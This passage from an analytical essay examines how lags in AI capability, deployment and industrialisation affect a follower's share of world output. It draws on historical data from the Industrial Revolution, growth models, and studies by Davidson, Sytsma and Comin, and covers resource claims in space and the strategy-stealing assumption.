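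Revenue is a closer measure of output, but it reflects a company's share of the AI market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work when it appeared in January 2025, although it rivalled the best American models in tests. They think newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. A developer's revenue can therefore lag for much longer than its test scores. But $65 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output, so even losing the AI market entirely would reduce a country's share of the world economy very little today.

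That would change if AI and robots came to do most of the world's work, because a share of AI-run production would then be nearly the same as a share of output. The next table shows how much of its share of output a group would lose from a four-month lag at various growth rates. It assumes that the lag in production equals the lag in AI and that growth stays at the given rate. The last column gives the lag that would reduce a group with 99% of output, like the humans in Christiano's example, to half.

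| Doubling time of output | Basis | Doublings in four months | Final share of a group that had 99% | Lag that would leave it with 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 years | today's growth of 3% | 0.01 | 99.0% | 155 years |
| 2.6 years | 30% growth | 0.13 | 98.9% | 17 years |
| 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 0.17 | 98.9% | 13 years |
| 1 year | Binder; Davidson soon after AGI | 0.33 | 98.7% | 6.6 years |
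| 1 month | possible near the limits of technology | 4 | 86% | 6.6 months |
| 2 weeks | possible near the limits of technology | 8.7 | 19% | 3 months |

The dispute over 30% growth matters little for a follower a few months behind. Even if Binder is right and Jones is wrong, a four-month lag would reduce the 99% group's share by only about a third of a percentage point. The large losses are in the last two rows, which have the weakest evidence.

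A longer lag would matter sooner. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start would give the leader four times the follower's production, which he thinks could decide a war.

### From a capable model to higher output

A follower that matches the leader's AI after four months may not match its output four months later. It still has to put the AI to work, and so does the leader. The lag in production is therefore:

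production lag = capability lag + (follower's deployment time − leader's deployment time)

If the leader takes 12 months to turn a new model into higher output and the follower takes 18, a four-month lag in capability becomes a ten-month lag in production. If the follower takes 12 months and the leader 18, the follower ends up two months ahead in production.

Kyle Dotterrer, an officer who does research at West Point's cyber institute, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that AI ideas now spread within months or even weeks, so deployment will decide who has the advantage. He writes that "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen," by which he means computing power, people who can adapt a general model to a particular job, and organisations that can adopt it quickly. He is writing about military power, but factories need these things too. The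 US Department of Defense has ordered its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, but he doubts that it has enough suitable computers or keeps enough of its specialists to do so.

A follower with a short capability lag can still have a long production lag if it has less computing power. Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it appears, but the number of copies they can run depends on how many chips they have. Dotterrer reports that the United States has over 4,000 data centres and China about 400. The centres vary greatly in size, so the ratio of computing power may be quite different. If it were ten to one and both countries doubled their computing power every year, China would need 3.3 years to reach the amount the United States has now. China could have equally good models throughout and still be more than three years behind in the amount of work they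 did.

In other respects China could deploy AI faster. Dotterrer writes that China has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States and is adding new capacity 15 times as fast. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity is one of the slower things to expand, so a country with spare power might be able to build and run robots earlier than a rival with slightly better AI.

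Early in such a build-out, a delay would also reduce a country's robot production much more than its total output. In Binder's model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If it rose from 100,000 a year to 10 million in three years, it would double about every five and a half months. A country four months behind would then make only 60% as many robots as the leader. The delay would barely reduce its total output over those three years, because robots would still account for only a small part of it. The gap in robots would matter more as robots took over the rest of production, including the making of more robots.

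## What Britain's industrial lead shows about lag and share

No large economy has ever doubled in a year, so the closest historical test of these calculations is the Industrial Revolution. Britain industrialised first, and other countries adopted its methods decades later.

The shares and doubling times below follow from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates in his table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*. Each doubling time covers the period since the previous date.

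| Year | Britain's share of world output | Doubling time of British output | Doubling time of world output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1500 | 1.1% | | |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 104 years | 340 years |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 68 years | 133 years |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 34 years | 75 years |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 37 years | 33 years |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 59 years | 38 years |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 29 years | 18 years |

Britain outgrew the rest of the world by the widest margin between 1820 and 1870. If both had kept growing at those rates, Britain would have reached half of world output in about 2060. But growth in the rest of the world sped up, and Britain's share began to fall. British output grew elevenfold between 1870 and 1998, while its share of world output fell by almost two-thirds. In the table, Britain grew fastest after 1950, when it was losing share.

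### The eightfold rise

Forethought's essay uses Britain as a precedent. Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He says a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70%, well past the half he thinks a leader needs.

Maddison's figures show an eightfold rise in Britain's share only if the count starts in 1500, as Davidson's does, more than 250 years before the Industrial Revolution. By 1700 the share was already two and a half times its 1500 level. It roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870, and didn't quite double from 1820 to 1870. If the United States repeated the rise since 1700, Davidson's calculation would give it 51% of world output instead of 70%. Repeating the rise since 1820 would give it only 37%. So the precedent barely supports him, or doesn't support him at all, when the count starts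 near the Industrial Revolution. The early figures are also the least reliable. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Maddison warns that estimates for the centuries before 1820 are less well documented and involve more conjecture.

About half of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output came from population. Between 1500 and 1870, British output per person went from 1.3 to 3.7 times the world average, a factor of 2.9. Britain's share of the world's people rose from 0.9% to 2.5%, a factor of 2.8. Better production methods may have helped feed the extra people, but the lag in copying those methods only partly explains why other populations grew more slowly.

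Maddison counts the colonies separately, so Britain's share doesn't include their output. India alone produced 12% of world output in 1870, more than Britain did. But war and conquest still affected Britain's share by affecting world output. China's output fell by 17% between 1820 and 1870, a period that included the Opium Wars and the Taiping Rebellion. India's rose by only 21%, while output in the rest of the world more than doubled. If China and India had kept pace with everyone else, Britain's share in 1870 would have been 6.6% instead of 9.1%.

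Some of that difference reflects late copying, since neither country industrialised in those years. But a country that merely fails to copy keeps its old output, so a lag can't explain why China's output fell. The figures also don't show how much Britain gained from markets and raw materials it controlled by force.

### Five followers, counted in British doublings

To compare lags, we need a date when each country began to industrialise. The economist Walt Rostow proposed dates for what he called the "take-off" into sustained growth, and put Britain's at about 1783. His dates are rough, because industrial growth usually began gradually and in only a few regions.

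British output doubled about every 35 years between 1820 and 1913. Output per person took about 61 years to double, because the population was growing too. The 35-year figure applies to a country's total output, and the 61-year figure to its standard of living. The predictions in the next table use the 61-year figure and assume that each follower retraced Britain's path with a constant delay.

| Country | Start of take-off | Delay behind Britain | Doublings of British output | Doublings of British output per person | Predicted output per person in 1913 (Britain = 100%) | Maddison's estimate for 1913 |
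| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 1830 | 47 years | 1.3 | 0.8 | 59% | 71% |
| Belgium | 1833 | 50 years | 1.4 | 0.8 | 57% | 86% |
| United States | 1843 | 60 years | 1.7 | 1.0 | 50% | 108% |
| Germany | 1850 | 67 years | 1.9 | 1.1 | 47% | 74% |
| Japan | 1878 | 95 years | 2.7 | 1.6 | 34% | 28% |

The formula fits these countries poorly. Four of the five were richer than it predicts, and the United States, which started later than France or Belgium, had overtaken Britain. Japan comes closest to the predicted level, but its output per person was already only 39% of Britain's in 1820, so much of the gap in 1913 probably had older causes.

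The American case also shows that it can be hard to say which country is leading. Maddison cites research by Stephen Broadberry, who found that American manufacturing was already more productive than British manufacturing by the middle of the nineteenth century, several decades before the American economy as a whole moved ahead. On Rostow's dating, the United States was still a follower at about the time its factories took the lead. The date when the whole economy moved ahead is also disputed. Our World in Data reports that Ward and Devereux put the United States ahead in output per person by the 1870s, while the conventional estimate is the early twentieth century.

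This is a weak test of the formula because the predicted gaps are small. All five countries were less than two doublings behind in output per person, and differences in land, schooling or war can easily outweigh a factor of two or three. If output doubled every month, a one-year lag would produce a gap of a factor of 4,096, which those differences could hardly outweigh.

The followers did better than predicted mainly because their lags shrank. Germany's output per person in 1820 was about what Britain's had been in 1640, so Germany was 180 years behind. By the same measure, it was 44 years behind in 1870 and 30 years behind in 1913. But Britain's growth in output per person rose almost fivefold, from about 0.26% a year between 1700 and 1820 to 1.25% a year between 1820 and 1870. Germany's lag shrank only fourfold from 1820 to 1870, so its output per person fell from 63% of Britain's to 58%.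 It recovered to 74% by 1913, when British growth had slowed a little. France's output per person similarly fell from 67% of Britain's to 59%, then rose to 71%.

This measure counts against the assumption that a lag stays the same when growth speeds up, because France and Germany shortened their lags almost enough to keep pace with Britain's acceleration. It can't confirm the formula, since it calculates the lag from the gap in output.

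### First use and full use

Britain tried to keep some of its methods at home by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway, and by 1790 he was spinning cotton in Rhode Island with machines like those Richard Arkwright had put to work in England about twenty years earlier. The United States was twenty years behind Britain if the lag ended with Slater's mill, or sixty if it ended with Rostow's take-off.

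Economists have measured lags of both kinds for many technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Mestieri give figures for each of their 25 technologies. The next table shows the average lag for some of them, and how intensively the average country used each one compared with Western countries.

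| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use (Western average = 100%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The fall from 130 years to six probably exaggerates how much copying has sped up. Comin and Mestieri's paper is dated 2017, too early to record a 50-year lag for the internet. They also had usable internet estimates for only 42 countries, and countries that had barely begun to use it are less likely to be among them. The lags run from the date of invention, so they include the time the leading countries took to adopt each technology, and a follower's lag behind the leader is shorter than these figures.

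The last column shows why a short adoption lag can be misleading. The average country began using the internet quickly, but used it less than half as much as Western countries did. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito measured lags in a way that accounts for this difference. In a paper quoted in the blog post *Technology Lags* (2009), they looked at ten technologies in 185 countries and asked how many years earlier the United States had used each one with the same intensity.

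Suppose that using a technology half as much gives a country half the benefit. The country then loses as much as it would from an extra delay long enough for output to double, which is 35 years if output grows by 2% a year. By this rough calculation, the effective lag for the internet would be over 40 years instead of six.

Incomplete use matters less when growth is very fast. Using technology half as intensively puts a follower one doubling behind at any growth rate, so if output doubled every month, it would add only one month of delay. Low intensity explains much of the recent gap between rich and poor countries, but it is probably not the main danger for a follower in a fast-growing economy unless it gets worse with each new technology.

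Over the past two centuries, non-Western countries fell further behind the West in how intensively they used new technologies. Comin and Mestieri estimate that their intensity of use, relative to the West's, fell by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented. They calculate that differences in adoption lags and intensity together account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

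Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that, for a typical technology, differences between countries shrank by 4% a year, which would halve them in about 17 years. The differences shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. This looks like the opposite result, but the two findings are compatible if followers catch up on each technology as it ages while the leaders keep introducing new ones.

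### Catch-up growth in the twentieth century

Some followers later grew much faster than the leader, by then the United States. Davidson attributes this catch-up growth to countries adopting technologies they did not have to invent. The next table shows output per person for three countries that caught up at least partly and two places that fell further behind. The figures for Japan and Africa are Maddison's own, and the others come from the Maddison Project, a group of scholars who continue his work.

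| Follower | Period | Output per person at start (US = 100%) | At end | Doublings behind at start | At end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 20% | 69% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| South Korea | 1973–2018 | 14% | 69% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| China | 1973–2018 | 6% | 24% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Argentina | 1913–2018 | 60% | 34% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Africa | 1950–2008 | 9% | 6% | 3.4 | 4.1 |

Japan's output per person doubled every nine years between 1950 and 1973, while America's would have taken 29 years to double at its pace in that period. Part of Japan's growth was recovery from the war, which had left the country poorer in 1950 than in 1937. Catch-up also raised Japan's share of world output from 3% to almost 8% in those 23 years, and China's from under 5% in 1973 to 11% in 1998.

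Argentina began much closer to the leader than Japan did and still lost ground. Argentines could buy foreign machines and read foreign journals, so access to technology was evidently not enough. India is a more extreme case. Britain governed most of it in the nineteenth century, and British firms built railways there, but between 1870 and 1913 Indian output per person grew by 26% while Britain's grew by 54%. Colonial rule may have held India back.

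The Japanese figures fit the gap-closing model of Nelson and Phelps quite well. To go from 20% to 69% of the American level in 23 years, Japan would have had to close about 7% of the remaining gap each year, which corresponds to a mean lag of 14 years. At the American growth rate of that period, the model predicts that Japan would settle at about 75% of the American level. Japan reached 78% in 1989 and was at 70% in 2018. But this is one country, chosen because it succeeded, and the fit counts investment and post-war rebuilding as copying.

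Japan had decades to catch up, and the United States grew by only about a quarter in each of them. A follower closing the gap at Japan's speed would settle at 9% of the leader's output per person if that output doubled every year, and at less than 1% if it doubled every month. Followers with advanced AI could probably copy much faster than Japan did in the 1950s, but they would have to copy about 100 times faster to stay at even half the level of a leader whose output per person doubled every month.

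## When followers recover the lost share and when they do not

Japan was trying to catch up with a leader that grew slowly. If the leader doubles every month, whether a follower recovers its lost share depends on what eventually stops the fast growth and on who has taken scarce resources by then.

In one example, two parties start with equal capital. The leader's capital starts to double every month, and the follower's starts to do so six months later. The follower's old growth would add only about 1% to its capital during those six months, so the figures below leave it out.

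### Growth that settles at a high rate

Let K be a party's capital, meaning its machines, factories and power plants. Let A be the output that one unit of capital produces each month when machines do all the work. If the party reinvests a fraction s of its output and nothing wears out, then:

dK/dt = sAK

Capital therefore grows at the rate sA, and a better method raises A. At the start, the leader's A jumps to the level at which sA is 0.693 a month, which doubles its capital monthly. The follower's A makes the same jump six months later. The ratio of the follower's capital to the leader's changes as follows:

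d/dt ln(K_F / K_L) = s(A_F − A_L)

For six months A_F is far below A_L, and the ratio halves every month until it reaches 1/64. Then A_F catches up with A_L, the right-hand side becomes zero, and the ratio stays where it is. The follower's technology is now as good as the leader's, but it has only about 1.5% of the capital and 1.5% of the output. (Before it catches up, its share of output is lower still, because each of its machines also produces less.)

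The same thing happens if A rises gradually. Adding up the differences then gives the earlier formula for a series of accelerations, with sA as the growth rate.

In today's economies, a country with few machines tends to grow faster than one with many, because when the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the last. Followers lose this advantage under dK/dt = sAK, because a machine that needs no worker is as productive in a large stock as in a small one. To catch up, the follower would have to reinvest a larger fraction of its output than the leader does, or find better methods. If the follower doubled 1.1 times a month and the leader doubled once, the follower would need five years to make up the six doublings it had lost.

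No economy could double every month for five years, since two years of monthly doubling would already make it 17 million times larger. A follower stuck at a 1.5% share therefore has reason to care what ends the doubling.

### Growth that stops at a ceiling

Better methods will presumably run out at some point, but even if A stops rising, capital keeps growing at the rate sA and the follower stays at 1.5%. Growth stops only when capital runs short of something it needs, such as land, minerals, sunlight or somewhere to release waste heat.

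Suppose each party's territory can support 4,096 units of capital with the best possible technology. The leader reaches that ceiling in month 12, and the follower, which retraces the leader's path, reaches it in month 18.

| Month | Leader's capital | Follower's capital | Follower's share | Follower's share if growth had continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 11% | 11% |
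| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 14 | 4,096 | 256 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 18 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 50% | 1.5% |

The follower regains all of its lost share in six months, with most of the recovery in the last two. Its lag doesn't affect its final share. With a five-year lag, it would still have returned to 50%, but not until five years after the leader stopped growing. A milder version of this happened to Britain, whose share fell as countries that industrialised later grew faster, although Britain never reached a ceiling.

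The final division depends on how much capital each party's territory can support. If the follower's land and energy could sustain only half as much capital as the leader's, the follower would level off at a third of the total, however quickly it copied.

### Resources claimed while the gap is open

So far each party has kept the territory it started with. If large resources still belong to nobody, the parties may claim them during the months when their sizes are very unequal. If they do so in month 12, in proportion to their output, the follower gets about 1.5% of the new resources. In month 18 its technology and its use of its own territory match the leader's, but its share of the claimed resources is still about 1.5%, which limits how much it can ever build with them.

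Most cases would be mixed. Let u be the fraction of all usable resources that the parties claim while the follower is at its low point, and let them hold the rest in equal parts from the start. If output at the ceiling is proportional to resources, then:

follower's final share = (1 − u) × 50% + u × 1.5%

With a tenth of all resources up for claiming, the follower ends with 45%. With half, it ends with 26%, and with nine-tenths, 6.4%.

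The share a follower can claim depends on when it makes the claim. If the parties waited until month 16, the follower would have 20% of output and could claim 20% of the new resources. If they waited until month 18, it could claim half. A follower that expects growth to stop could therefore gain a lot by postponing the claim briefly, and the leader could lose as much.

A follower's share of new resources need not match its share of output. Suppose each party's share is instead proportional to what it spends on claiming resources. If a follower with one sixty-fourth of the leader's output spent half its own output on claims, while the leader spent 1%, the follower would get 44% of the new resources. The leader could easily respond by spending more, so this would work only if the leader failed to notice or cared less about the distant future.

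### Davidson's Grabbing New Resources Argument

In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that claiming new resources is a second way for a country to outgrow the world, separate from superexponential growth. He calls this the Grabbing New Resources Argument. The most important unclaimed resource is sunlight, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold if raw materials did not run short. A country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power could use it to take the resources of the whole solar system. It would then hold more than 99.9% of all resources, and Davidson thinks it could plausibly secure those beyond the solar system as well.

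This puts u within a billionth of 1 in the weighted average, so an equal share of everything on Earth would add less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point to the follower's 1.5%.

Davidson distinguishes between locking in dominance and creating it. For example, the United States might have 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If it claims none of the solar system's resources, it will reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries will catch up. If it claims those resources in proportion to its output, it will keep its 90% share permanently, which locks in its existing dominance without increasing it.

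To become dominant, a country would have to claim a share of resources larger than its share of world output. Davidson asks whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. The ratio of its share to its rivals' share would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 9, so each unit of its output would have to claim more than six times as much as a unit of theirs. That could happen if whoever arrives first can keep others out. Davidson finds this kind of winner-takes-all contest plausible but does not try to settle whether it would happen.

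Locking in is the better supported of the two, because it needs only proportional claims and property that lasts. But it can only preserve a gap that already exists, and there would be little inequality to preserve if followers copied within days or if output doubled only every few decades.

Christiano's earlier remark that little is lost by colonising space some decades later applies to the total, not to how it is divided. If both parties in the example start six months later, the total hardly changes and each still gets half. If only the follower starts six months later, the total again hardly changes, but the follower's share falls from 50% to 1.5%.

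### What a late start in space would cost

*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how an early start might lead to control of the Sun's energy. The first mover mines asteroids, makes solar collectors from the material, and uses their power to mine more. Enough collectors in orbit around the Sun would form a Dyson swarm. After four years of this cycle, the first mover has about 80 times the collector area it launched. If it began with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

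A factor of 80 is 6.3 doublings, close to the six in the example of monthly growth, but these doublings take four years instead of six months.

The essay estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years, which its author calls a subjective opinion in the comments. A commenter pointed out that a colony doubling every month could take Mercury apart in about four years if heat and other limits did not interfere. A follower six months behind would hold about 1.5% of the equipment for nearly all of that time.

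Early collectors might not keep their sunlight, though. A later party could build closer to the Sun and shade them, and the first party could then build closer still, until the collectors overheated. The essay treats this as a reason to expect a single winner with the best design. Shading also means that a follower whose technology had caught up could take back energy the leader thought it had secured, unless the leader could stop it by force.

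Whether force would succeed is uncertain. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he often heard people claim confidently that space warfare favours the defender, and that their confidence surprised him. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that it does at about 80%. If defenders do have the advantage, the leader's 98.5% would be safe from a follower that had caught up, and the follower's 1.5% would be safe from the leader. Early claims to other stars have a further advantage, because a ship that leaves late cannot overtake one already travelling at nearly the speed of light.

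Space may matter less than these calculations suggest. Davidson commented under *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that Earth may have so much room for growth that one party would become dominant before anyone built much in space. Claims on the Sun would then mostly preserve the existing division.

### Decisive economic advantage

A lead could also last without any land grab, if being ahead helped the leader pull further ahead. Sytsma (2026) examines when this happens in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback widens an initial lead until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this is only a growing economic gap, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could use it to coerce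 anyone.

His model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful. Let a and b be the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own, through copying and similar forces. Let β measure how much wider use improves quality, because developers learn from it, and let ρ measure how much better quality widens use. When a and b are both positive, the lead grows if:

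βρ > ab

If both gaps would close at 20% a year, ab is 0.04, and the lead grows once β and ρ both exceed 0.2. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it does not require AI that improves itself. If the leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster than others can copy, a becomes negative and the lead always grows.

When hardware is scarce, another feedback loop can dominate. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from using it, and earns more again. Let c be the rate at which the hardware gap would close on its own and μ be how strongly extra income widens it. The lead then grows if βμ > a(c − μ). With a and c at 0.2 and β at 0.5, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.1 turns a shrinking lead into a growing one. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, even though it slows the leader's expansion.

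Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of three months to two years and followed each run for 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the two sides were on course to converge. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. The remaining runs were technically diverging, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

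These proportions are weak evidence of how likely a lasting lead is, because they depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew the self-reinforcement of AI quality uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and every positive value makes the lead grow, so 62.5% of the draws were bound to diverge. Among the other 1,500 or so runs, a little over half converged, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The runs still show that a lead can become extreme without self-improving AI, though it did so in few of the cases he tried.

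He also based the rates at which gaps close on ordinary experience, such as how quickly research loses its value and how fast people adopted smartphones. If AI made a and b each ten times larger, ab would be a hundred times larger, and a flywheel that now looks strong would no longer overcome copying.

In Sytsma's model, a follower that catches up in technology gets its share of output back. Once the gaps in quality and use have closed, the gap in ordinary capital closes too, halving every 8 to 14 years, because Sytsma assumes diminishing returns to capital. The follower would not recover its share if robots could build robots without limit, as in dK/dt = sAK.

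The report's preface calls falling behind "essentially permanent", but its conclusion says that outcomes are not necessarily permanent and that rivals can in principle contest them. The conclusion fits the model better. The equations contain no finite resource to claim and no ceiling at which the leader must stop. Sytsma also notes that if followers put more effort into copying as the gap widened, the gap could stabilize at a very large size instead of growing forever.

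### Standards and supply chains

Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's supply chains and construction. Ecosystem containment used technical standards, certification and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Strongest version of the response | Runs that avoided a hundredfold gap, with self-improving AI | The same, without self-improving AI |
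| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 1% | 19% |

All these runs would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years. Acting earlier helped most where AI was improving itself. Introducing strong denial near the start raised the proportion of runs that avoided the hundredfold gap from 12% to about a quarter.

The simulations assume that the follower can impose such controls, which is doubtful for a party with 1.5% of output unless it owns something the leader can't replace quickly, as the Netherlands does with ASML. Davidson's essay for Forethought suggests that such leverage might not last long if the leader grows fast. He supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, because no country makes everything it needs. If the leader's economy still doubled monthly, it would make up that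 loss in about seven weeks. If it doubled yearly, it would need 19 months, and the threat of ending trade would be much stronger.

The leader could use the same tools to stop the follower from recovering. It might refuse to sell parts for robot factories, or set standards that only its own products meet. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, it stops growing, so each month of obstruction delays the follower's return to 50% by a month but does not reduce the share it finally reaches. The follower's loss becomes permanent if the leader can keep obstructing it indefinitely, or long enough to claim the remaining resources first.

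### Buying, sabotage and coercion

The leader could also buy what the follower owns. Davidson raises the possibility that American companies will capture most of the gains from selling AI and gradually buy most of the world's physical capital. At month 6 of the example, the follower's entire capital stock is one unit, and the leader adds 64 units over the next month. Until the follower learns the new method, its machines are worth more to the leader than to their owners, so many owners would be glad to sell.

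Selling machines need not do the follower lasting harm, because it can build more once it has the method. Selling land, mineral rights or other things in fixed supply can permanently lower its share of the economy. If the follower sold half of its territory, its share would level off at 25% instead of 50%, even with perfect technology.

Ownership can also help the follower. If the follower held a tenth of the leader's capital from the beginning, and the leader did not confiscate it, the follower would own 7.4 of the 65 units in month 6, or about 11% instead of 1.5%. Investors can therefore share in growth they do not know how to produce, provided that the leader sells shares and respects foreign ownership.

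Sabotage lengthens the lag, and each extra month puts the follower another doubling behind while the leader is still growing. Davidson describes how a single AI company might try to keep its monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules, fighting antitrust cases or attacking its rivals' computers. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, because industrial capacity on that scale can be turned to military use.

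Military coercion could end the contest before any ceiling let the follower catch up. From month 6 to month 12, the leader outproduces the follower 64 to 1. It could destroy the follower's new factories or force it to accept limits on how much it builds. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a case with a much smaller margin, in which a first mover with about five times its rival's energy might attack the rival with lasers or missiles, though the essay leaves the exact method uncertain.

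### Whether followers would act in time

All this assumes that followers let the leader get ahead. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argued that a one-year gap would be decisive, and that for this reason any group with the technology to start growing would do so at once, so no such gap would arise. This is a good argument against the idea that a capable rival would wait, but it doesn't apply to a rival that wants to start and can't because it lacks the AI, the chips or permission from its own government.

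Rivals that cannot start in time may still bargain or threaten. Davidson notes that other countries might refuse to let a leader take the solar system, because the leader could then dominate them completely. In response, the leader might credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

A follower whose relative strength halves each month stands to get far more by bargaining early. As an illustration, suppose the two parties could fight over all future resources, each one's chance of winning equals its share of capital, and fighting would destroy 30% of what is at stake. In month 1 the leader has two-thirds of the capital, so it can expect 47% of the resources from a war, while the follower can expect 23%. Both would prefer any agreement that gives the follower between 23% and 53%. By month 6 that range has fallen to between 1% and 31%.

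A leader that accepted an equal division in month 1 would be tempted to break the agreement in month 6, when it could win more by fighting. The follower therefore needs something harder to break than a promise, such as inspectors in the leader's factories or joint control of launch sites. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such commitments easier. He thinks a wasteful race to colonise space is a suitable subject for agreement because all sides would want to avoid it. But he also describes "locust-like" agents that value consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. These agents would lose nothing by racing, so others could offer them no reason to stop.

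The leader's allies might hesitate too. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Afterwards, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by a shared ideology, and a single country could forbid its regions to break away.

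Secrecy could prevent bargaining, because others cannot negotiate over a claim they have not noticed. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives about a 20% chance that someone could disguise a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining, and then only briefly. A commenter objected that the necessary technology barely exists, and that developing it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be very hard to hide.

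Existing law offers followers limited protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming any part of space, but its assumption that states will run space activity is ageing, according to The Space Review. American law and the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding agreements on space, already let companies mine asteroids.

*How to make the future better* lists stronger options, including bans on owning certain space resources and a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone uses them. Some of these rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. A conditional rule is probably easier to agree on now, while nobody knows who will lead. But the 1% trigger may come too late if growth is very fast. A space economy that doubled every month would go from 1% of the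 Earth's present output to 100% in less than seven months, and governments would have to start enforcing the rule in that time.

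## How much delay the strategy-stealing assumption can tolerate

A follower that knows how much of its share it is willing to lose can work out how late it can afford to be. A lag of n doublings divides a group's odds by 2^n, so the longest bearable lag is:

n_max = log2(starting odds / lowest acceptable final odds)

If humans start with 99% of output and want to keep at least 90%, the ratio of their output to the rest can fall from 99 to 9, a factor of 11. They can therefore tolerate a lag of about 3.5 doublings. Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the lag in calendar time.

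| Loss the group will accept | Longest lag in doublings | If output doubles every 25 years | Every year | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 99% to 90% | 3.5 | 86 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 months |
| From 99% to 50% | 6.6 | 166 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| From 60% to 50% | 0.58 | 15 years | 7 months | 18 days |
| A small group loses a tenth of its share | 0.15 | 3.8 years | 55 days | under 5 days |

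The best open-weight AI models are probably six or seven months behind the leading models on difficult tasks. If production lagged by the same amount and output doubled every year, a majority with 99% of output would keep nearly all of its share, but a small group would lose about 30% of its share. If output doubled every month, even the majority's share would fall to about half of total output.

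### Why there is no single limit

Taylor's proof requires each human group to do as well as the AI, which allows no lag. Christiano asks only that each group gain a similar amount of influence. If "similar" means at least 90% as much as the AI gains, the lag can be at most 0.15 doublings (the last row of the table). With that lag, humans together would still have 98.9% of the total. With a lag of one full doubling, each group would have only half as much as the AI, but humans together would still have 98%. So the conclusion Christiano wanted from the assumption can nearly hold even when the assumption is clearly false for every group.

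A large majority can tolerate more delay because a tiny rival must grow a lot before it makes up much of the total. A group with 99% of the economy loses a tenth of its share after a delay of 3.6 doublings, compared with 0.15 doublings for a small group.

The lags in the table are in addition to any lag the group already had. A small country that has long been 20 years (0.8 doublings) behind can be 0.95 doublings behind before it loses a tenth of its present share. If output comes to double every month, the country would have to cut its lag from 20 years to 29 days to stay within that limit.

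The limit also depends on whether the follower can recover. If growth stops at a ceiling and nobody has claimed new resources in the meantime, followers eventually return to their old share, so they can tolerate any lag. If the parties instead divide unclaimed resources in proportion to output when the follower is at its lowest point, a group that starts with 99% and wants to finish with 90% can be 3.5 doublings late if all resources are up for division, 4.5 if half are, and 10 if a tenth are. If less than one eleventh of resources are up for division, the group can meet its target however late it is.

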